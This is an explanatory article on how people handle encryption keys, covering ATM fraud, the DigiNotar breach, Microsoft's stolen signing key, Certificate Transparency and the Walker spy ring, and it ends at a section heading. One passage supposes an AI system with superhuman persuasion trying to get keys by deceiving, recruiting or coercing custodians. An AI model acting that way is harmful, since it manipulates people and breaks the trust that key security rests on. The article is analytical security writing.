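# Certificate authorities, key custodians and coercion: the human layer of encryption

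## Where people handle the keys of an encrypted system

Encryption turns readable data into a form that nobody can read without the right key, which is a secret number. Its human layer is the people and organisations that create these keys, store them, activate them, approve their use and recover them if lost. A key custodian is any person or organisation that holds a key or a share of one, or can order its use.

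*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) compares a key to the combination of a safe and notes that even the strongest safe will not stop a thief who knows the combination. The document is a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption rules for federal agencies.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Shared-key encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the usual example. Both parties need the key before they can exchange encrypted messages, and each additional holder adds another way for it to leak.

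Public-key encryption uses a pair of related numbers: a public key that anyone may know and a private key that the owner keeps secret. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and only the matching private key can decrypt it. Most systems combine public-key and shared-key encryption. The parties use public keys to agree on a fresh shared key, then encrypt the data with it.

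A private key can also make a digital signature. The owner combines the key with a document to produce a number, which is the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key made the signature and that the document has not changed since. A thief who has the private key can produce signatures that pass the same check.

All of this depends on the sender having the right public key. If an attacker substitutes her own key, she can read the message and re-encrypt it for the intended recipient. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker poses to each side as the other. The usual defence is a certificate, a statement of which public key belongs to which website or person, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority (CA).

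A web browser checks certificates in a chain:

1. The maker of the browser or operating system ships it with a list of root certificates, each containing the public key of a CA.
2. The CA uses the private key behind its root certificate to sign a certificate for an intermediate key.
3. The CA uses the intermediate key to sign the website's own certificate.
4. When a user opens the site, the browser verifies the website's certificate with the intermediate public key, and the intermediate certificate with the root public key. The site also proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate.

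The chain ends at the root, which carries only its own signature. A browser accepts the root because people at a software company put it on a list of trusted roots. Before the CA signs a certificate, somebody there, or a procedure that somebody there wrote, also has to verify the applicant's identity. An intruder can create false certificates by obtaining a CA's private key, or just by getting the CA's systems to sign them, as happened at the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011. Replacing a stolen root key is slow and expensive because, as Barker and Barker point out, everyone who relies on it has to install a new one.

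### Why the cipher is a poor target

The crudest attack on a cipher is to try every key. A 128-bit key, the shortest that AES allows, has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker can test 10^18 keys a second, which is generous: it is roughly the number of elementary operations that the largest supercomputers perform in that time, and testing one key takes many operations. Then

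3.4 × 10^38 keys ÷ 10^18 keys per second = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 10^13 years.

That is several hundred times the age of the universe. On average the attacker would find the key in half that time, which is still far too long to be practical. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years to try every key.

The estimate applies only to shared-key ciphers, because public-key methods rest on mathematical problems that may have shortcuts. Barker and Barker warn that future quantum computers are projected to defeat the public-key methods now in common use, and work to replace them is under way. The estimate also assumes a randomly generated key, but Barker and Barker concede that people often break the rules for generating and handling keys. A password that unlocks a 128-bit key may be far easier to guess than the key itself.

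### The life of one key

People handle a certificate authority's signing key at every stage, even though a company owns the key and a machine does the arithmetic. Barker and Barker write more generally that when an organisation, device or program owns a key, one or more humans represent or sponsor the owner.

**Generation.** Managers decide who may do what, and technical staff then create the key pair inside a tested device. A CA's device is normally a hardware security module (HSM), which resists tampering, stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them.

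The private key stays in the module. Security staff control the room, and administrators control the accounts that can reach the device. Barker and Barker recommend that no human see an unprotected private key and that the organisation log every access to one.

Authorised operators must activate a stored key before it can be used, typically with passphrases or smart cards. csf.tools' *CEK-02*, a security control on key-management roles, recommends that two or more people should control a single process and that no one person should know the whole key or the whole passphrase behind it. Some organisations go further and set a threshold, a rule that any k of n custodians must act together.

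When a certificate authority uses its signing key, registration staff or an automated check first confirms the applicant's identity. An officer or a program then sends the certificate to the module, which signs it. The module checks that the request comes from an authorised account, but the people and programs that handle the request earlier must judge whether the applicant is honest.

**Backup and recovery.** Administrators copy the key to a second protected device, and other custodians restore it if the original fails. Barker and Barker advise against backing up most private signing keys, because a second copy weakens the claim that only the owner could have signed. They allow an exception for a CA's key if the copies stay under the owner's control. People have a much stronger reason to back up keys that encrypt stored data, because the data can't be read without the key.

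**Destruction.** When the key is no longer needed, staff erase every copy, including backups and any on paper. Anyone who suspects a theft before then is supposed to report it so that the CA can revoke and replace the key, but this helps little if the theft leaves no trace.

### What Anderson found in the banks

The classic evidence that these human steps matter more than the cipher comes from cash machines. Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, examined how criminals had actually defrauded automatic teller machines (ATMs), then the largest use of encryption outside government. British customers were complaining of "phantom withdrawals" they had not made, and their banks replied that the systems could not be at fault. In 1992, hundreds of customers went to the High Court in London and retained Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, as an expert. Anderson (2015), in *Why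 Cryptosystems Still Fail*, later put the numbers at 2,000 people suing 13 banks for £2 million.

For the 1993 paper, he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed statements from victims and searched the literature. He also drew on his work designing encryption equipment for the financial sector.

Most of the ATMs Anderson describes used a secret "PIN key". The bank encrypted the customer's account number under this key and turned the result into a four-digit number. It then added an offset, digit by digit, so that customers could choose their own PIN. In Anderson's example, a computed 0224 plus an offset of 6565 gives 6789. Anyone who had the PIN key could forge a card for any account at the bank. The designers wanted to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two members of staff colluded. Anderson judged that most banks failed to achieve this, through "implementation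 blunders, ramshackle administration, or both".

His cases fall at nearly every stage of a key's life:

| Stage | The safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Senior managers and auditors jointly create a key for traffic between banks | A contractor had lent them the laptop they used; it logged the key, and he later used it to decrypt the bank's PIN key |
| Storage | The PIN key stays inside a security module, a forerunner of today's HSM | Many banks never bought the modules, and their system programmers could find the PIN key without much effort |
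| Activation | Two officials each type half of a key into the ATM | Branch managers, who disliked waiting around, gave the halves to the maintenance engineer |
| Backup | Separate custodians hold the chips containing the master keys | The staff had changed since anyone last used the chips, and an engineer received both |
| Destruction | Staff lock up or destroy set-up keys after use | Staff left keys in open correspondence files |

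The contractor stole nothing and claimed he had done it for fun. Other failures were expensive. One bank had kept its losses low by requiring two people to handle unissued cards and PINs, until a well-connected manager abolished the rule to cut costs. Losses rose tenfold, and the managers who understood why did not want to risk their careers by objecting. At another bank, a clerk issued himself an extra card on the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe her complaint, and the thefts were discovered only when the clerk confessed.

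Anderson also looked for the subtler technical attacks that equipment makers had designed their products to stop. Only two of the cases he lists led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as implementation failures. The banks' cipher was itself weak. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) had a 56-bit key, and a study Anderson cites estimated that searching for one inter-bank key would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time, which he considered well within the means of organised crime. Yet he describes no theft carried out that way. Thieves had easier methods even then, and a 128-bit key now makes a brute-force search impractical.

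Anderson's conclusion that "most" failures were of this kind looks sound as a ranking of causes, but the exact share is unknown. He worked for one side in a lawsuit, withheld some material for legal reasons, left many banks unnamed, and had no register of frauds from which to calculate a percentage. His informants included former employees and convicted criminals, who are well placed to describe petty theft but not the work of a codebreaker nobody caught. However, his cases are detailed, and his conclusion has some support from people with very different information. After hearing him present some of the results in April 1993, a senior scientist from the US National Security Agency said that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation.

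A second qualification, more important for what follows, is that a thief could exploit many of the human mistakes Anderson describes without fooling or bribing a custodian. One small institution issued the same PIN to every customer because of a programming error. Some security modules generated keys from a clock, which left about a million possible keys (2^20) instead of 2^56. Anderson's paper shows that organisations handle keys badly, but not that manipulating their staff is the best way to attack them.

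### What attackers want, and how they reach custodians

An attacker may want a copy of the key, the use of it, or a custodian's approval, and each calls for a different defence. An attacker with a copy can decrypt or sign anywhere, at any time, without the owner seeing, until somebody revokes the key. The contractor with the laptop had a copy. An attacker with only the use of a key never holds it, but gets the owner's equipment to apply it. Technicians at one of Anderson's banks found that they could calculate customers' PINs on test equipment that shared its keys with the live system, and some sold this service to local criminals. Locking the technicians out would have stopped them from calculating more PINs, but the PINs already sold would still have been useful to the buyers.

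When a custodian approves an operation himself, he uses his own credentials and the system records a valid instruction. A hardware security module (HSM) gives good protection against copying keys. It gives much less protection against an intruder who can send it requests, and almost none against an authorised person who decides, for whatever reason, to approve one.

There are four ways of reaching that person.

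- **Deceit**, or social engineering, leads him to give access or an approval under a false belief. In 1992 criminals set up a market stall in High Wycombe and had customers swipe their cards and type their PINs into a terminal wired to a computer.
- **Recruitment** makes him a knowing accomplice, usually for money. The result is an insider, someone who misuses access that was properly his, though plenty of insiders recruit themselves.
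- **Legal compulsion** is a court or government order. Anderson warned equipment suppliers that a court could have their design notes and source code seized for hostile experts to examine; an order for a key works on the same principle.
- **Violence**, together with threats and blackmail, is coercion. Anderson remarks that bank managers and accountants willingly shared the keys to a branch safe because the arrangement protected both of them from having their families taken hostage.

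Splitting a safe's key between two people protects against some methods of attack better than others. It makes kidnapping either person less useful and forces a briber to find two willing people, but it does little against a court order addressed to the company that employs them both. Attackers who seek help also risk being reported. Two men tried to enlist a university student to help them break a bank's private cipher, and the student went to the police.

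### The question of cost

The central question is whether an adversary with superhuman persuasion or organisational reach would get a key most easily through the people who handle it. Superhuman persuasion means outperforming the best human persuaders at the same task. Organisational reach means the ability to coordinate many identities, contacts and operations at once over months. The adversary might be an AI system or a group of people using one.

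Better persuasion would raise the chance that any one custodian gives in to deceit or recruitment, and might make a threat more credible. Reach matters most when the key requires a threshold of custodians, because the attacker then has to win over several before any of them discusses the approach with the others. Calling the route through custodians "cheapest" has to take into account time and the risk of exposure as well as money. It also has to compare that route with every other way to get the key, including software flaws and keys left in open files, and not only with 10^13 years of guessing.

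## DigiNotar, 2011: a certificate authority signs for an intruder

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a private collaboration among Dutch notaries. By 2011 it was a certificate authority whose root certificate was trusted by browsers around the world. It issued certificates to the Dutch state, which used them for vehicle registration, the property register and citizens' online log-in. It also issued "qualified" certificates, which are used to make electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. That summer an intruder got DigiNotar's servers to sign hundreds of false certificates, and someone used one to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran.

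The fullest account is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that DigiNotar called in on 30 August 2011. Fox-IT copied the disks of 265 systems and searched the records of the web servers, the firewall and the CA servers. It had limited time, and much of its evidence came from machines the intruder had controlled, so several of its figures are minimums.

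### From a public web page to the signing servers

The intruder got in on 17 June through two public web servers. Both ran an old version of DotNetNuke, a program for managing websites, with publicly known security holes. One server held a settings file containing the password to a database in DigiNotar's office network. The password was the account's user name followed by "12345!". The firewall allowed the connection, and the intruder was active on the database server the same day.

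The intruder needed two more weeks to reach the CA servers. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, and nobody could connect to the CA segment directly from the internet. The intruder relayed remote-desktop connections through the web servers, over the port normally used for encrypted web traffic. These connections let the intruder see and operate machines deep inside the company and, on 1 July, gain access to the CA segment.

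*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, adds that all the CA servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one administrator's name and password opened all of them. The password was weak enough to guess by brute force. The servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, though an ordinary antivirus program would have recognised some of the tools the intruder left there.

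The intruder then spent nine days on trial and error, much of it at night or at the weekend, and obtained a first rogue certificate, for *.google.com, on 10 July at 13:05. The asterisk makes one certificate valid for Google's mail, documents and other services under that name. By midnight the intruder had 283 certificates. Two more bursts, of 124 each on 18 and 20 July, brought the total to 531. The names on them included Skype, Facebook, the Tor anonymity network and the CIA. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could identify only certificates with conspicuous names like these, so there may have been others.

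They report no sign that the intruder deceived, bribed or threatened anyone at DigiNotar. People there had left a program unpatched, stored a password in a file and protected an administrator's account badly. The intruder could exploit all three mistakes without speaking to anyone, so being more persuasive would have helped little.

### Why the safeguards did not stop the signing

DigiNotar had carefully restricted physical access to its CA servers. A visitor from the public area needed an electronic card to open the first door, then had to pass through a sluice, a set of interlocking doors with a separate card system. To enter the inner room, authorised staff placed a hand on a biometric scanner and typed a PIN.

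The procedure for issuing a certificate was careful too. A customer applied through the website, and staff checked the application in an administrative program. Two people had to approve it under the company's "four-eyes principle". Another employee, in a separate room, then sent the request to a CA server, whose software signed it automatically.

DigiNotar kept the signing key in a hardware security module (HSM). Before the software could use the key, an authorised employee had to put a smartcard into the module and enter a PIN.

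None of these controls prevented the intruder from getting certificates signed. The intruder came in over the network, so the doors didn't matter. The two approvers worked in a program upstream of the CA server, but the intruder was already on that server and could submit requests there directly. The smartcard and PIN were needed to activate the key, but once it was active, the module would sign whatever the CA software sent it.

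DigiNotar left keys active because a CA must regularly publish a signed list of the certificates it has revoked, and signing the list requires an active key. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that six of the eight CA servers had been producing these lists automatically. Leaving the keys active for this purpose also made them available to the intruder.

DigiNotar used one of its keys to issue certificates for card payments in shops, and it told Fox-IT that the smartcard for this key had stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. The intruder had also taken over the server for that CA, but could not have made it sign without the card. This was the only CA that Fox-IT felt able to clear, and the finding depended on DigiNotar's statement about the card.

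The HSM still provided some protection. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe no theft of a private key, so the intruder seems to have used DigiNotar's keys without copying them. The last known rogue certificate dates from 20 July, and the last signs of the intruder in the network date from four days later. But the end of the intruder's access did not invalidate the certificates already signed, and the Google certificate was not due to expire until July 2013.

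The investigators also had trouble establishing what the intruder had signed. The CA software kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled with full administrator rights, and somebody had deleted or altered database records there. On the server that issued qualified and government certificates, the log has a gap of about eight hours on the night of 2 July. The HSM kept its own short log, but switching the device off erased it, and nothing useful remained by the time Fox-IT arrived. DigiNotar had no record of when its staff had inserted or removed the module's smartcards.

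Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that an offline record of the cards could have cleared some of the other CAs. Without one, Fox-IT could not rule out that the intruder had made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. The only safe course was to revoke every certificate the affected CAs had issued, including government certificates, although Fox-IT had not proved that any of the government certificates were false.

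### Forty days without a warning

DigiNotar had an automated daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, nine days after the first rogue certificate, it immediately showed a mismatch.

According to Prins, the staff revoked 128 certificates that day, found and revoked 129 more over the next two days, and revoked another 75 on 27 July. They also found a script containing a message from the intruder, and on 25 July they consulted an outside security firm. On 28 July they learned that someone at an Iranian internet address had been checking whether a rogue certificate was still valid. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident.

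DigiNotar had not warned the public about the intrusion. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, puts the company's failure to promptly tell its customers or the authorities first among the major issues in the case. Fox-IT's investigation was technical and does not explain why DigiNotar withheld the news. A plausible guess is that managers feared disclosure would damage a business that depended on trust.

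DigiNotar's staff revoked 332 certificates across the three batches. Fox-IT later recovered records of the same number of rogue certificates from DigiNotar's databases, which suggests that the staff revoked everything they could see. Those records did not include the Google certificate that did the damage, whose serial number survived only in a deleted file.

To check whether a certificate has been revoked, a browser can send its serial number to the CA that issued it. Under the standard of the time, DigiNotar's server normally returned "good" for any serial number DigiNotar had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of. Between 30 July and 29 August, it returned "good" for the rogue Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses.

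The mass interception began on 4 August, sixteen days after DigiNotar discovered the breach. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely fed false answers to DNS servers, which look up the addresses of websites, so that people looking for Google arrived at an impostor's site. Most browsers accepted the site as genuine because it had the rogue certificate. The attacker could capture passwords and e-mail, or steal the cookie that keeps a user logged in and use it to open the mailbox later. Someone who controls a mailbox can also reset the owner's passwords elsewhere.

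About 95% of the addresses were in Iran. Those sampled from the rest were mainly proxies and other relay services that people use to hide their location. The figure of 300,000 victims is rough, since several people can share one address, one person can use several, and some older browsers did not check the certificate's status.

Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack because it checked Google's own sites against additional rules, a method called pinning. It rejected the rogue certificate even though DigiNotar's signature on it was valid. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. DigiNotar learned of it the next day through the German and Dutch government response teams. Its staff could not find the certificate in their system, so they created a new one with the same serial number and revoked that.

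On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. DigiNotar formally reported the intrusion to the police on 5 September, 48 days after finding it, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The government had difficulty doing without DigiNotar's certificates. The last government-accredited ones stayed in force until 28 September, and the tax administration accepted some risk and kept using others after that.

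If DigiNotar had told browser makers on 19 July, they would have had more than two weeks to block its certificates before the mass interception began. Technical failures let the intruder sign the certificates, but the intruder remained free to use them because DigiNotar kept silent.

### The link to Comodo

The message in the intruder's script included a Persian slogan that Fox-IT translates as "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". The same words had appeared after a March 2011 attack on another CA, Comodo, which also led to rogue certificates. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* notes that an anonymous hacker claimed responsibility for both attacks, Comodo's first.

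Someone posting as "ComodoHacker" signed a small program with the private key for the rogue Google certificate, which is better evidence than a slogan anyone could copy. The intruder also once connected for a few seconds without the usual masking, exposing a home broadband address in Iran. It is less certain whether the same person carried out the interception. Hoogstraaten and colleagues use separate terms for the intruder and the interceptor, although the first three status checks on the Google certificate came from an address already linked to the break-in.

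### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

Microsoft faced a different problem in May and June 2023, when a group known as Storm-0558 used a stolen copy of one of its keys. When a user logs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a token, a signed statement of who the user is. Storm-0558 signed its own tokens with the stolen key, which Microsoft had created in 2016. The group read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel that investigated major incidents for the US government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to China.

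The key belonged to Microsoft's consumer service and should not have worked on government and business mailboxes, but a flaw made them accept its signatures. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures in Government Email* reports the Board's finding that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after an outage.

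| | DigiNotar, 2011 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker had | Use of keys inside an HSM | A copy of a key |
| What it produced | False website certificates | False log-in tokens |
| How the attacker got it | Largely reconstructed | Unknown in March 2024 |
| Who raised the alarm about the misuse | A Gmail user | A customer, the State Department |

Storm-0558 could sign tokens on its own machines, where Microsoft had no log to inspect. The State Department noticed the intrusion only because its staff had written their own alert, using a log that Microsoft supplied to customers of a paid premium service. Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from a quantum computer able to break public-key encryption to an insider who had stolen the key when Microsoft created it. Nine months later, the company still could not tell the Cyber Safety Review Board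 how or when the theft had happened.

We therefore can't tell from this case whether the intruders got the key through people or through machines. The Board did establish that Microsoft made a series of poor decisions related to the key. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely cause, and by November it had admitted to the Board that the account was inaccurate. It corrected the public account only in March 2024, after repeated questions. The Board judged the intrusion preventable and called the company's security culture inadequate.

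### Public logs that anyone can check

DigiNotar's intruder could hide certificates because the only records of them were on DigiNotar's machines. The main reform after 2011, Certificate Transparency, puts those records in public. In most modern browsers it works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft of it to several public logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits it to adding the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
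3. The CA normally puts the receipts into the finished certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks receipts from at least two logs.
4. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, read the logs and look for certificates they did not request.

A log also has to be hard to falsify. Its software computes a hash of each entry, a short value that would change if anyone altered the entry. It then hashes those values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which represents the whole log. The operator signs and publishes that hash. Proving that a certificate is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged. An operator who removed an entry could not produce that proof for anyone who had kept the earlier hash.

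Under these rules, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to choose on 10 July 2011 between leaving the Google certificate out of the logs, in which case browsers would have refused it, and publishing it where Google could have seen it seven weeks before the Gmail user did. Publishing a certificate does not block it, however, so someone still has to check the logs.

Unauthorized certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed for a year and a half. Cloudflare, a large network company, uses the address for a service that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina explained that its staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests. The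 tests used the CA's real signing keys.

Fina's staff had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before anyone complained, some within minutes, but kept issuing new ones. All twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs and offers customers a service that warns them of this kind of certificate, but it missed these for three reasons. The warning system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Its filters were too crude for the number of certificates the company handles, so staff could not keep up with the manual checks. And because the warnings were so noisy, staff had not switched them on for every domain.

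Outsiders found the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports before they noticed a third, *Incident Report*, which Zhang (2025) posted to a public mailing list while three of the certificates were still valid. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, began blocking the certificates within about nine hours of Cloudflare's notice, and Fina revoked the remaining ones the next morning.

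Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, though it could not verify Fina's statement that it had destroyed the private keys. An attacker would also have needed to intercept traffic from a user whose software trusted Fina, and Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not trust it by default. But Cloudflare considered the discovery lucky, because most programs that use its look-up service do not check for log receipts. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and those programs would still have accepted them.

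Because of the logs, an attacker who fools or corrupts a CA's staff can no longer keep the certificate secret from the website's owner, provided the victims use a browser that demands receipts. The certificate can still go unnoticed if the owner doesn't check the logs, and even a company that runs the logs failed to do so.

### Shorter lifetimes

The other reform limits how long a bad certificate can last. Revocation depends on the CA knowing what to revoke and on the browser checking. An expiry date depends on neither. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of website certificates in steps:

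| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The DigiNotar case gives a rough test of how much short certificate lifetimes help. With a limit of 47 days, the rogue Google certificate issued on 10 July would have expired on about 26 August. The attacker could still have used it for the three weeks from 4 August, and DigiNotar's revocation on 29 August ended the attack only three days later than expiry would have. Short lifetimes help much more when nobody notices a theft, because the rogue certificate could otherwise have worked for two years. They do little against an intruder who keeps access to the CA and can have another certificate signed.

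A 47-day certificate needs renewing about eight times a year, and few organisations will want to do that by hand. Programs will request most certificates, and other programs will check the applicants. An attacker will then have fewer clerks to deceive, but more to gain from taking over the accounts that run those programs.

### Who can withdraw trust

Only the makers of browsers and operating systems can carry out the threat behind all these rules, which is to stop trusting a CA's certificates. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the main lists of trusted roots, and a public CA that they drop has little left to sell.

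Browsers could stop trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates at once because it was fairly small. With a larger CA, browser makers can avoid disrupting existing customers. Chrome and Mozilla decided to distrust certificates that Entrust, an established CA, issued after November 2024, citing problems with its compliance with security standards. Earlier certificates would stay trusted until they expired. Cloudflare notes that Entrust arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another company.

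This gives a small number of people at four American companies a good deal of power over which CAs the world's browsers trust. It also acts as a check on CAs and governments, including Kazakhstan's. In July 2019 internet providers there, acting for the government, told customers to install a state root certificate on their phones and computers. None of the four companies had approved it, but once a user installed it by hand, the state could issue a certificate for any website and read that user's traffic through a man-in-the-middle attack. By putting pressure on users, the state avoided having to break into a CA or compel one to cooperate.

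Certificate Transparency did not help, because browsers do not require log receipts for certificates under a root that the user has added. In August 2019 Google, Mozilla and Apple therefore made their browsers reject the Kazakh root even where users had installed it. The government tried again with a new root in December 2020, and the same three companies, joined by Microsoft, blocked that too.

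## The Walker ring and Postbank: insiders who copied keys

The intruder at DigiNotar needed two weeks to get from a public web page to the signing servers, but an insider's job provides that kind of access from the start. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling copies of its encryption keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and the FBI did not arrest him until May 1985. Postbank, the banking arm of South Africa's Post Office, suspects its own employees of printing a copy of its master key in 2018 and stealing it.

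### What a key list was

The Navy sent orders to its ships by radio. Soviet stations could record the signals, so the Navy used shared-key encryption. The sending and receiving machines needed the same settings, which operators changed every day. A key list gave each day's settings for the month ahead. Some machines used key cards instead.

The most widely shared keys were for the fleet broadcast, a one-way channel from shore stations to ships at sea. WordDisk's *KWR-37*, an encyclopedia article on the receiving machine, says the key changed at midnight Greenwich time and new cards went out each month to every ship and many bases ashore. Because ships listening to the same broadcast needed the same key, anyone who copied one ship's card could read orders meant for the others.

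The Soviets also had some of the machines. In January 1968, North Korea captured the spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board, then the most widely used US cipher machine. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the armed services had always assumed a captured machine was useless without the key lists. This was true, but Walker was supplying the Soviets with those lists.

### How Walker copied the keys

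In October 1967 Walker was a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) describes how he photocopied a document there, pocketed the copy and drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day. The papers he brought included the following month's key list for the KL-47, an older cipher machine.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, distrusted strangers who offered to sell secrets, but its officers could tell that Walker's list was genuine by comparing its markings with those on National Security Agency (NSA) papers from another spy. Walker left with a few thousand dollars. *Decade of the Spy*, an official history of US counterintelligence, dates this visit to late 1968, but Walker and two of the KGB officers involved all gave the earlier date.

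The KGB gave Walker a miniature camera and a device for reading the wiring of the KL-47's rotors. He was an authorised courier, so he could carry documents out of headquarters and photograph them in his room on the base. He left the film at hiding places near Washington about twice a year. At first, each delivery had to fit inside a soda can.

The Navy kept strict account of its key cards, but WordDisk notes that they were easy to copy. An inventory can reveal a missing card, but not whether somebody photographed a card and put it back.

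In a 2005 master's thesis, Laura Heath, a US Army major, examined why the Navy's system was so defenceless against one sailor acting alone. Schneier reproduces the abstract in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*. Heath concluded that far too many people had access to the keys and that the audits could not, even in theory, have detected illicit copying. Several organisations shared responsibility for security, which left gaps between them.

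Navy veterans who commented on Schneier (2005) objected that Heath had identified the wrong machine. They wrote that the KW-7 protected two-way links and a different model protected the fleet broadcast. They knew the equipment better than she did, but the mistake does little to weaken her argument, since Walker sold keys for both machines.

The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from handling keys alone. A Navy training text, *Keying Material Superseded keying material*, calls this two-person integrity and requires two authorised people to be present whenever someone handles the material. One of the veterans, a retired cryptologist, recalls that the Navy imposed the rule on cryptographic material after Walker's arrest. Staff then kept the keys in a safe within a safe, and one group knew the outer combination while another knew the inner one. He remembers scheduling the two groups as a nightmare.

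If he is right, the Navy had not yet introduced a two-person rule when Walker copied most of the keys he sold. A second person in the room would have made it much harder for him to photograph them. But people might not have followed the rule for all 17 years, given that the branch managers Anderson describes readily handed both halves of a key to one engineer to avoid waiting.

### Friends and relatives

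Walker retired from the Navy in July 1976 and lost his direct access to secrets. By then he had recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman he had met in 1970. According to *Decade of the Spy*, Walker assessed him for about four years, then made his proposal in a San Diego restaurant in 1974, when Whitworth was about to leave the service. Walker said he would sell the information to criminals. Whitworth agreed and re-enlisted, and learned only later that the buyer was the KGB.

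At a meeting in Casablanca in 1977, Walker's KGB contact angrily denounced the recruitment, and Walker agreed to bring in nobody else. But he later recruited his brother Arthur and his son Michael.

| Member | Access | Payment | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker | Navy communications officer until 1976 | About $1 million | Life |
| Jerry Whitworth | Navy radioman until 1983 | At least $332,000 | 365 years |
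| Arthur Walker | Engineer at a defence contractor | $12,000 for two documents | Life |
| Michael Walker | Clerk on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* | $1,000 for more than 1,500 documents | 25 years |

The estimate for John Walker comes from the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024), and *Decade of the Spy* reports the other payments. Spread over the whole period, $1 million is less than $60,000 a year. Whitworth's pay started at $2,000 a month and rose to $6,000.

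Walker also tried and failed to recruit his daughter Laura, who was in the Army. Three of the four people he is known to have asked to steal for him agreed, which is a high rate for a crime that carries a life sentence. But the four were a close friend and members of his own family. Arthur was in serious financial trouble and owed him money, and Michael wanted to please his father. A stranger could not have counted on any of that. Whitworth's recruitment does show that a persuader can make someone more willing to steal by lying about who is buying the material.

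### A million messages

Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer who defected in the summer of 1985, told the FBI that Walker's material had enabled the KGB to decipher more than a million messages. His figure is the usual measure of the damage, and it implies that the Soviets paid Walker about a dollar per message.

Yurchenko's number is second-hand, because he had not worked on the case. The KGB briefed him after the arrest so that he could advise on how Walker had been caught. In *Ultra and the Walker Case*, Smith (1997), a Navy captain, nevertheless thinks the true number of exposed messages was probably much higher. He compares the case with Britain's reading of German naval signals in the Second World War.

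The number of messages is a poor guide to their value. The Soviets could use old keys to decrypt recorded messages, and Smith judges that many were months old by the time anyone in Moscow read them. He thinks the worst harm came from what the Soviet navy learned over the years about its own weaknesses and the direction of American weapons development. Walker claimed that he supplied mostly expired key lists, which the Navy guarded less closely, and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones. USNI News doubts that many commentators believe him.

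In June 1985 The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported a view of the loss as "serious but not catastrophic", and the chief of naval operations said the Navy had the problem "bounded". Yurchenko's account led officials to judge the damage more severe. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker. A KGB official had told Yurchenko that the effect on the United States in a war would have been devastating.

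The Navy had no log of what Walker had photographed, so it had to bargain with him for the list. He pleaded guilty and agreed to give a full account and testify against Whitworth in return for a lighter sentence for his son. Ruder's *Treasonous Tides* (2025), a history of more than 50 espionage cases affecting the Navy and Marine Corps, traces this kind of bargain to the Navy's earlier prosecution of Brian Horton, an intelligence specialist who offered secrets to the Soviet embassy in 1982. Under the deal, which investigators named after Horton, a spy who confesses everything and passes a lie-detector test gets a shorter sentence. Ruder values the confession above the punishment because commanders can adjust their plans once they know what the enemy has.

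### Why nobody suspected the keys

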